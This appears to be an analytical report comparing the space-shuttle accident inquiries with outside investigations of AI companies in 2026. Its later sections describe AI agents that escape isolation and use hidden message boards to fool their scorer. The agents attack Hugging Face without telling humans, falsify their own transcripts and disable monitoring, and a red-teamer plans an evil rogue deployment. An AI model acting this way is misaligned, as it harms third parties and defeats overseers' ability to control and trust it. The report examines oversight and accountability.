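Five of the 13 Columbia board members came from outside government, among them a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had also served on the Rogers Commission. NASA hired all five as employees. The board said the main reason was that members might be sued over their work, which it expected to include examining the contract under which a private company ran much of the shuttle's operation. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives federal employees protection against such lawsuits.

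Hiring them also kept the board outside the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In May 2003 the Orlando Sentinel reported this under the headline "Board paid to ensure secrecy". In *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (Secrecy News, 2003), Steven Aftergood accepted that the members were honest, but thought they had lent their prestige to the idea that nobody could investigate such a disaster in public. Gehman called the suggestion that NASA pay had compromised the board "hogwash".

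The board's own chronology partly supports the critics. The board considered the open-meeting law soon after it began work, well before it added members. It also said that the lawsuits were one of its considerations in making members federal employees. The board therefore probably made them employees partly to avoid the law, although fear of lawsuits may well have been reason enough. The board did hold public hearings and frequent press briefings, and NASA's Inspector General could attend any proceedings that did not involve confidential witness statements.

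### Protecting what witnesses said

Witnesses in the Columbia investigation spoke under a promise of confidentiality. Investigators recorded and transcribed each interview, and the witness signed the transcript to confirm that it was accurate. The board kept the transcripts in a separate database that NASA's own investigators could not open, and the public could not obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. However, the board promised to tell NASA and Congress if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence, even in a confidential statement.

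The board had more difficulty withholding the interviews from Congress than from the public. SpaceNews reported that Gehman first told senior members of the House Science Committee that they would see information from the interviews, then wrote to say that they would not. Under the compromise that ended the dispute, a courier could bring a member of Congress a printed statement but had to stay in the room and take it away afterward. The committee accepted these restrictions as a one-time arrangement and expressly kept its right to subpoena witnesses and documents.

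Robert Hotz, who had served on the Rogers Commission, told the Orlando Sentinel that secret testimony was "bullshit in an accident investigation". Gehman argued that making the statements public would discourage witnesses in later investigations. The Challenger inquiry supports Hotz less clearly than it seems to, because its two most important early sessions, on 10 and 14 February 1986, were closed. Public hearings on 25–27 February brought out more about the launch decision and the history of the seals, but by then the commission already knew what to ask.

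### The records that explained Challenger

Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in its right booster. Rubber seals called O-rings should have closed the joint, but the cold had stiffened them. Many of the most important records concerned what NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem beforehand.

Some of the history of O-ring damage came out through a leak to the press. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, had warned about it in a 1985 memo. The New York Times published the story on 9 February 1986, the day before the closed session. When Cook testified, Rogers challenged whether he was qualified to assess an engineering question. After the hearings at the end of February, the commission set out to document how much both organisations had known, and its staff interviewed dozens of people about the joint.

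At the closed session on 10 February, Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, volunteered the most damaging fact when he told the commission that his company had recommended against launching. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had argued in a teleconference with NASA that it was too cold to fly. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986) recounts that McDonald, who was at the launch site, warned NASA that he would not want to explain the decision to "a board of inquiry".

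The commission had to reconstruct the teleconference largely from memory, and it lists 37 people it interviewed about the call. Rogers was frustrated to find that another contractor's position on the launch was also unclear. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes him as saying that the process should require people to take a stand, and "you should have a record of it".

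The commission seems to have uncovered the launch constraints through its own investigation. A launch constraint is a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not flying. In mid-1985 the manager of the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed one because of O-ring damage, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission found that NASA had no system to ensure that all levels of management considered such constraints and waivers.

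A subpoena would not have helped the commission uncover the teleconference before 10 February, because its members did not know the call had taken place. Once McDonald told them about it, they could ask for the charts and question everyone on the line. A commission with the right to see every formal decision about the joint, however, might have found those decisions without a tip, if somebody had the time to read the files.

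### The records that explained Columbia

Cameras filmed a piece of insulating foam hitting Columbia's left wing during launch, and NASA never hid this. The shuttle programme's manager was discussing possible causes on television the day after the accident. Many people at NASA doubted that something so light could do fatal damage. The board settled the question in July 2003 by firing a block of foam at a shuttle wing panel, which smashed a large hole in the panel.

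The earlier foam strikes showed that NASA had come to accept a known hazard. The board found that foam had fallen from the tank on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable images. Foam had come off the same part of the tank at least six times before, most recently in October 2002. Most of this information was in NASA's photographs and engineering files, which the board requested and examined.

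The other decisive records were the e-mails and interviews that the board used to trace each request for images of Columbia's damaged wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get the images, which would have required the military's help. Managers turned the requests down or let them drop, and NASA never took the images.

By early March 2003 NASA had released some of the engineers' e-mails itself. Defense Daily complained that the release was selective and that the messages all fitted one or another of NASA's own theories. The board could obtain more through written requests, impounded data and confidential interviews. None of the e-mails came by subpoena, but the appendix on the board's methods does not trace individual e-mails, so it is hard to say which ones the board requested and which NASA offered.

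The board did not want to depend on NASA's filing system, though at first it stored many of its documents in a NASA-owned database that had no full-text search. The Justice Department then built the board a separate database, which let the board see everything that NASA's Columbia task force produced without letting the task force see the board's work. By the end, the new database held more than 75,000 documents, over 45,000 of them from the task force.

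NASA's documents proved more reliable than its leaders' opinions. The board's findings on foam contradict O'Keefe's statement to Congress on 12 February that, whatever the causes turned out to be, "complacency is not one of them".

### The 2005 law

Gordon's bill aimed to prevent another argument over independence in the next investigation. In an announcement carried by SpaceNews, he said that NASA had only needed to follow the successful model of the Challenger commission. The bill proposed 15 members, including the chair of the NTSB, and barred NASA personnel from serving as members or staff. It also went further than the Challenger model by providing for subpoenas.

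A House subcommittee approved the bill in October 2003. That version gave the president 30 days to appoint the commission, according to Government Executive's *House panel creates commission to probe future space tragedies* (2003). Congress included the idea in a wider NASA law, Congress' *Public Law 109–155* (2005), and cut the deadline to seven days. The provisions are now chapter 707 of title 51 of the United States Code. An accident or a deliberate act obliges the president to appoint a commission if it leads to one of these losses:

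- a shuttle is lost;
- the space station is lost or can no longer do its job;
- the country loses another crewed craft, orbital or suborbital, that the federal government owns or is using under an agreement to fly a government astronaut or a researcher it funds;
- someone aboard one of these craft is lost, whether crew or passenger.

The original wording in OpenJurist's *42 USC 16842* covered vehicles that the government owned or used under contract. Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) shows that Congress later added suborbital vehicles and a looser kind of NASA partnership called a Space Act Agreement. The law would cover a SpaceX or Blue Origin lander carrying NASA astronauts to the Moon, but not a purely private tourist flight or a capsule that returned badly damaged with everyone alive.

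The U.S. Code lets the commission take sworn testimony and require witnesses and documents "by subpoena or otherwise". Federal agencies must give it information when the law allows. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the agency's in-house technical review group, must supply data and technical help on request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §70705*. The subpoena power matters most for private companies, from which NASA now buys much of its spaceflight, because an executive order like Reagan's can give investigators access to NASA's files but not to SpaceX's.

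Seven days is longer than the Columbia board took to start and about as long as Reagan took to issue his order in 1986. Someone must secure the evidence in that first week, probably NASA and its contractors.

### Did it matter that neither board had a subpoena?

Both boards established the causes of their accidents without a new law giving them powers, which is good evidence that political backing and cooperation can be enough. Reagan's order left NASA little room to argue about handing over documents. Pressure from Congress helped the Columbia board secure its independence in 17 days, and a new law would probably have taken much longer. Even Thiokol, which the order did not bind, promised the Rogers Commission its full support early on. It had good reason to cooperate because its NASA contract was up for renewal that year.

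Cooperation had serious gaps, though. The Rogers Commission spent its first days hearing from NASA officials but did not learn about the teleconference until McDonald spoke. Dozens of people knew about it, so the commission might have found out even if he had stayed quiet, but the people who had made the decision to launch would have had longer to run the investigation into it.

McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, another Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, later complained that the company sidelined them after they testified. By May 1986 members of the House were discussing the treatment of Thiokol's whistleblowers. A subpoena might have given the two men some protection, because an employer can less easily blame someone for answers that the law required. The Columbia board tried to protect witnesses by keeping their testimony confidential, which may work better than a subpoena but gives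 the public less to check.

Congress could also issue subpoenas in both cases, and its committees were holding hearings into each accident. If NASA had refused a request from Gehman, it could have expected the House Science Committee to demand the same thing by subpoena. The boards' success without subpoenas is therefore weak evidence of how a board would do if no one had subpoena power.

NASA is also unusually exposed to political pressure because the president appoints its head and Congress sets its budget. A private company with no large government contract has much less to fear from a congressional committee. Congress is not always willing to apply that pressure, however. Opening the House hearings on Challenger in June 1986, Robert Roe admitted that Congress had been "too shy in finding fault with NASA" (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*,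 1986).

Political backing helped these two boards more than any legal power of their own. That backing worked partly because Congress could have compelled NASA to answer and controlled its funding. The 2005 law gives a future commission its own legal powers, but only after a loss.

| Question | Rogers Commission | Columbia board | Commission under the 2005 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the documents? | NASA at first, then the commission | The board, through written requests | The commission |
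| Can anyone punish a refusal? | The order set no penalty, though the president could discipline his own officials | Not the board, which could only complain to NASA and Congress | Yes, by asking a court to enforce a subpoena |
| Can it interview staff, and with what protection? | Yes, with sworn testimony in public and closed hearings | Yes, with unsworn statements that stay confidential | Yes, and it can compel sworn testimony |
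| Can it test the hardware? | Its own experts checked tests by NASA and Thiokol | Its own team could run independent tests | It can call on NASA's engineering centre for data and technical help |
| Who controls publication? | The commission wrote the report and sent it to the president and NASA | The board, which released its report to everyone at once | Gordon's bill called for release to the president, Congress and the public at once |
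| When does the right begin? | With the president's order, six days after the accident | On the day of the accident, under NASA's plan | When the president appoints it, within seven days of a loss |

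## What outsiders have been allowed to see inside AI companies

Outsiders who examine AI companies have mostly had to rely on the companies' permission, whereas NASA had reason to fear Congress if it refused the Columbia board's requests. In 2026 the evaluator METR got unusually deep access twice. In the spring, four companies let it study their internal models, though no particular accident had prompted the study. In the summer, OpenAI let it investigate a break-in that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out at another company. Members of Congress, a federal regulator and the state of California have since demanded records.

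### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. According to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report also documents 44 incidents in which agents cheated or overreached. The count depends on what the companies noticed and were willing to share, so it is better evidence that this behaviour happens than of how often it happens.

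METR had to negotiate its access to the companies. The law firm that advised METR describes agreements with the participants and a private report for each company (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

Besides reading documents and running models, the project included three weeks of work inside Anthropic by a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Wiblin explains in *Landmark new METR report* that the red-teamer's job was to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to get away with a rogue deployment. Someone in that position can learn how the safeguards work in practice, which a company's written description of them may not reveal.

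METR's warning matched later events much more closely than Richard Blomberg's general warning about the space shuttle had. But METR's assessment covered February and March, so it could not have found the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI has said its agents were using during training from May. Occasional inspections go out of date quickly when companies train new models every few months.

### Government evaluators

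The US and UK governments also test models before release, under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This access lets evaluators run a model and measure what it can do, but it doesn't automatically include the company's own transcripts, staff messages or training records.

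Evaluators who run their own tests, however, have their own records. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. The actions involved real accounts and services outside the test, according to a letter from members of Congress to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The institute could report this itself, but outsiders learned about the much larger incident inside OpenAI only from the companies involved.

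US agencies may see less than their role suggests. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models' risks, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He presumably thought they did not already have it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

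In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

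OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, mostly to work on fooling the program that scored them. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but none told a human.

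The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and ended on 13 July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that AI agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone, probably an autonomous AI agent, had broken in. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

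### Six days at OpenAI

Eight days later OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public account of what outsiders have seen inside an AI company after something went wrong. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models for its analysis.

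The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they collaborated. METR had suggested similar questions in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour.

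OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the shared system, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Those dates left out the message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI was investigating and fixing the problem.

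These limits kept the investigators from looking for organisational causes like those the Columbia board found at NASA. METR and Redwood could explain in detail what the agents did during one week in July, but they had no mandate to ask why OpenAI kept running the test or who had decided that its safeguards were good enough.

Within the agreed scope, OpenAI gave the team raw transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR had been able to test internal models in the spring, when it was not investigating an accident, but in its summer investigation it could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not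 use it either.

### Who chose the transcripts?

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more when they asked for broader data. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the search missed most of what had happened.

The team discovered on its second visit that the transcripts were incomplete. It took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

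OpenAI had earlier decided against assembling a more complete set of transcripts, saying it would take too long, and the team had agreed to publish with the gaps clearly described. After seeing the second draft, OpenAI collected a much larger set and invited the team back. The new set covered every agent whose transcript mentioned the message board during the relevant week. It contained 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 with the earlier ones. When the team repeated its check, it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that wrote them, and believed it had found the source of six more.

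The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. By then they could also follow the agents' larger projects from beginning to end. If they had published after the first visit, as planned, they would have disclosed the report's gaps but missed one of its most important findings.

This episode is good evidence that voluntary access can work, since OpenAI helped to show that the first set of records was inadequate and replaced it with a better one. But the team could test for gaps only because it could compare the transcripts with a second source, a copy of the whole message board. An investigator with only 285 transcripts would have had no easy way to tell that they left out most of what happened.

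### Too much to read

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board, about 63,000 of them ordinary messages. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, a little over a month of full-time work. Many were in a dense shorthand and would take longer to understand.

The transcripts were a much bigger problem. The team described most of them as very long, "often many millions of tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI removed some of the figures from the public report, so outsiders can only estimate the total. Suppose, conservatively, that the average transcript was 1 million tokens long, or about 750,000 English words:

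- 1,300 transcripts would contain about 975 million words.
- At 250 words a minute, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them.
- At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 32 years, or nearly 11 years for a team of three.

If the average was 5 million tokens, the same team would need more than 50 years. Much of a transcript is code and program output, which a reader could skim, but even at ten times the speed, the work would take at least a year. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have covered less than 0.3% of the lower total.

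The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The investigators had the model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or considering whether to alert a human. Other AI agents then examined the most striking examples and wrote reports on them. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so the team could not check all of them either.

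Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

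GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, so the investigators were relying on a model to report honestly on the behaviour of other copies of itself. They found no case in which it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Some conclusions depend much more than others on the AI readers. The number of agents on the message board comes from fairly simple searches, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker because it relies on AI readers looking for something subtle and mostly not finding it. Using a model from another company, or two models that could check each other, might have reduced the problem, but it would not have removed the need to trust some AI system, because no human team could have read everything in the time available.

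### Records that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified entries to show a different command or result from the real one. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the AI readers missed some cases that the investigators later found.

The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, not investigators. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. All the falsified entries that the team found were small, obvious experiments, and the team saw no sign that agents had managed to erase anything already in their transcripts by 13 July.

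Only a few entries in each affected transcript were false, so this does not make 7% of the evidence worthless. The more serious problem is that successful falsification would be hard to detect. The investigators argued that if agents had learned to conceal it completely, the transcripts would probably also contain attempts that were less obvious than the tests but still detectable. They found none, which is reassuring but does not prove that all the falsification was detected.

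Some transcripts were also missing stretches of activity because the computers running the agents had reset. The team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. The team thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed many messages but could not rule it out.

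Spaceflight investigators have not faced this problem, because the foam and O-rings that failed could not alter the films, photographs and test results that recorded the failures. A right to see an AI agent's transcripts is much less useful if the company keeps its only copy on a system the agent can tamper with. In this case, the best protection was that investigators could compare two sets of records, though these were not fully separate because the same agents could access both.

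### What OpenAI could keep out of the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms, which the parties had agreed in advance to keep. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

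A paraphrase is a poor substitute for an agent's exact words when those words are the best evidence of what it was trying to do. Some of the originals were so cryptic that the investigators marked parts of their paraphrases as uncertain. They also could not always go back and check. They added one story after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer confirm whether the agent had carried out its plan.

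The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because it comes from people who saw the missing passages. But it depends on the investigators' willingness to object, and they admitted feeling some pressure because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

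The table applies the six questions about access to both of METR's projects.

| Question | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the documents? | The companies shared non-public information under negotiated agreements | OpenAI set the dates and chose the first transcripts; METR's requests led to a fuller set |
| Can anyone punish a refusal? | No, and a company could leave without METR saying so | No, though METR could describe the gaps in its report |
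| Can it interview staff, and with what protection? | A red-teamer worked inside Anthropic for three weeks; METR had no legal power to protect anyone who spoke to it | Nine researchers answered questions; again METR had no legal power to protect them |
| Can it run the model? | Yes, including the companies' best internal models | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the main model involved |
| Who controls publication? | METR wrote the report, but companies could remove non-public information | METR and Redwood wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited quotations |
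| When does the right begin? | When the companies agreed, with no accident needed | When OpenAI agreed, 16 days after the attack ended |

### A strong precedent?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise a "strong precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. But Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release" (Casar, 2026). He objected to the narrow range of dates and pointed out that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

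Casar's criticisms are fair, and most repeat limits that the investigators had already described. But his letter also shows why it was worth letting outsiders in, because their access allowed him to argue in detail that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested. He cites the report's figures of about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

He wanted OpenAI to publish the logs, which would let anyone check the report. Publishing them in full would have serious drawbacks, since they contain working attacks and may contain stolen passwords and other companies' data. Congress could instead have asked to read them in private, as the House Science Committee did with the Columbia interviews.

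The investigation is limited as a precedent because OpenAI invited METR after the public already knew about the break-in, when refusing all outside scrutiny would have looked bad. It is less clear whether a company would do the same for an incident that nobody outside had noticed. Nothing obliges OpenAI to offer similar terms next time, or any other company to offer terms at all.

### What Congress asked for

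Casar and dozens of other House members first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking it to publish the logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks. The questions covered when OpenAI had discovered the attack, whether anyone had warned it of the risk, how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and whether agents had left notes for later models. The members sent Anthropic a similar letter about its own security lapses.

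OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, without the logs. It referred Casar to its conference presentation, its blog post, the METR and Redwood report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. According to Casar, these sources revealed that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI allowed its tests to continue each time.

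Casar listed nine subjects on which he was still waiting for answers. They included how many times models had reached the internet without authorisation, whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, what had happened to the data the agents took, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident. Several of these were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, so the limits OpenAI had agreed with the investigators also affected how much Congress learned.

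Casar considered Anthropic's response no better than OpenAI's. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office complains that Anthropic withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, including one about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to respond again, but a letter from members of Congress is a request, and neither company broke any law by giving a partial answer.

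On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent the company 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI first responded to both Hawley and Van Hollen by pointing out that it had already investigated and published a detailed report.

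### Federal subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had stronger powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency began investigating AI companies in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in.

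In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so even in an investigation of rogue AI agents, it has good reason to compare what a company told its customers about safety with what the company knew.

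On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, had warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

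*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC. The FTC has said little about the probe, so the public cannot yet judge what the subpoenas have added. METR and Redwood had weaker rights to information but published within six weeks of OpenAI's admission. The FTC may see far more, but it is gathering evidence for a possible lawsuit and has no duty to explain the incident to anyone.

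### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The department's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

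Bonta argues that this made OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also cited the independent reports on the incident as evidence of its openness, as it had in its reply to Casar.

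The lawsuit gives California another way to get records, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. A judge may keep some of that evidence confidential, and a settlement could end the case before much of it becomes public.

At least some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited an OpenAI research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He had every right to use these admissions, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer.

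## Who decides that an accident has happened

California is suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, even though a state official said in August that the break-in was not serious enough for OpenAI to have to report it. Many investigations and reporting duties begin only when someone calls an event an accident, a mishap or an incident, and the organisation with the most to lose from that label is often the first to decide whether it applies.

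### Hazards, near misses, accidents and incidents

A hazard is a condition that could cause harm. A near miss, which NASA calls a close call, is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and an accident is an event that caused it. The space shuttle's fuel tank tended to shed foam, which was a hazard. Each piece that fell off and did little damage was arguably a near miss, and the piece that broke open Columbia's wing caused an accident.

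US agencies define "incident" differently, so a report of "no incidents" would mean something different at each one. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) compares their terms. NASA calls any mishap or close call an incident, so the loss of Columbia was one. The Air Force uses the word only for events too minor to count as mishaps. In commercial spaceflight, the NTSB uses "accident" when someone dies or is seriously injured, and "incident" when debris damages an outsider's property in a way that could have killed someone.

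NASA sorts mishaps into four classes by cost and injury, with close calls below them. A case needs to meet only one of the tests for a class.

| Class | Cost of mission failure and property damage | Injury or illness |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | $2 million or more | Death or permanent total disability |
| Type B | $500,000 to $2 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
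| Type C | $50,000 to $500,000 | Time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer, or one or two people in hospital |
| Type D | $20,000 to $50,000 | A lesser injury that employers must still record |
| Close call | Under $20,000, but a mishap in the worst case | First aid at most, but a mishap in the worst case |

The destruction of a crewed aircraft is also a Type A mishap, as is an unexpected loss of controlled flight, with exceptions for planned tests and training. The Air Force's guide mentions only aircraft in this definition, while accounts of NASA's decisions in 2026 give the wording as "aircraft or spacecraft".

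A mishap's class "determines type of investigation to be conducted", according to *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, an older set of training slides from Space Grant. But classifying a mishap by cost is hard to do quickly, because the cost of a failed mission may take months to calculate. On the day of the mishap, managers may know only that something dangerous happened and that everyone survived.

### Starliner

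Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. The Space Review's *We failed them* explains that the capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over where it pointed. Four of the thrusters started working again, and the capsule docked.

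NASA spent the summer of 2024 deciding whether Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams could safely return in Boeing's Starliner capsule, then brought it home empty in September. Another thruster failed on the way down. NASA's investigators later found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed any crew on board. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

During all this, NASA declared neither a mishap nor a high-visibility close call, a label for events that matter more than their damage would suggest. It had used that label for Starliner's first uncrewed test in 2019, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). In 2024 the programme paying for the capsule investigated itself instead. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, said that "concern for the Starliner program's reputation" had influenced the decision (Wall, 2026, *'We almost did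 have a really terrible day.'*).

NASA's standing safety panel thought the lack of a declaration had practical consequences. A declaration would have prompted an investigation with the agency's safety office, according to Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*. Without one, NASA and Boeing staff were unsure who had authority to decide, what the priorities were and who was responsible for the risk. Charlie Precourt, a panel member, said that a prompt declaration after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication about who was making decisions and how they would decide on the crew's return.

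The investigators' 66 interviews support the claim about confusion. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the decision was made at one. Some felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One interviewee described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

It is harder to know how much a declaration would have helped. A separate inquiry would have given the engineers studying the thrusters some independence from managers who wanted Starliner to succeed. But NASA would still have had to decide, with incomplete data, how to bring two people home, and strong personalities would have argued about it whatever the event was called.

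NASA also made the safe choice without declaring a mishap. In its report on 2024, the panel, which had observed the meetings and heard the argument, commended NASA for putting the astronauts' safety first, according to The Spokesman-Review. The panel had no power to declare a mishap itself, and its strongest criticism of the missing declaration came a year later.

### The label arrives

In February 2025, eight months after the thrusters failed, NASA set up an independent team to investigate Starliner's crewed test flight. The team finished its report that November and recommended classifying the flight as a Type A mishap. NASA did so on 19 February 2026, more than 20 months after launch, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. The cost was roughly $200 million, about 100 times the Type A threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner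 CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

By then the investigation was over, so the classification could change little about it. Isaacman accepted the team's report as the independent review that a Type A mishap requires. The team had wanted the classification partly so that the flight would appear in NASA's mishap database, where later engineers might look for it. The classification also did not make Boeing's files public. NASA released the 312-page report with many technical details and most of the pictures of spacecraft systems blacked out, some at Boeing's direction.

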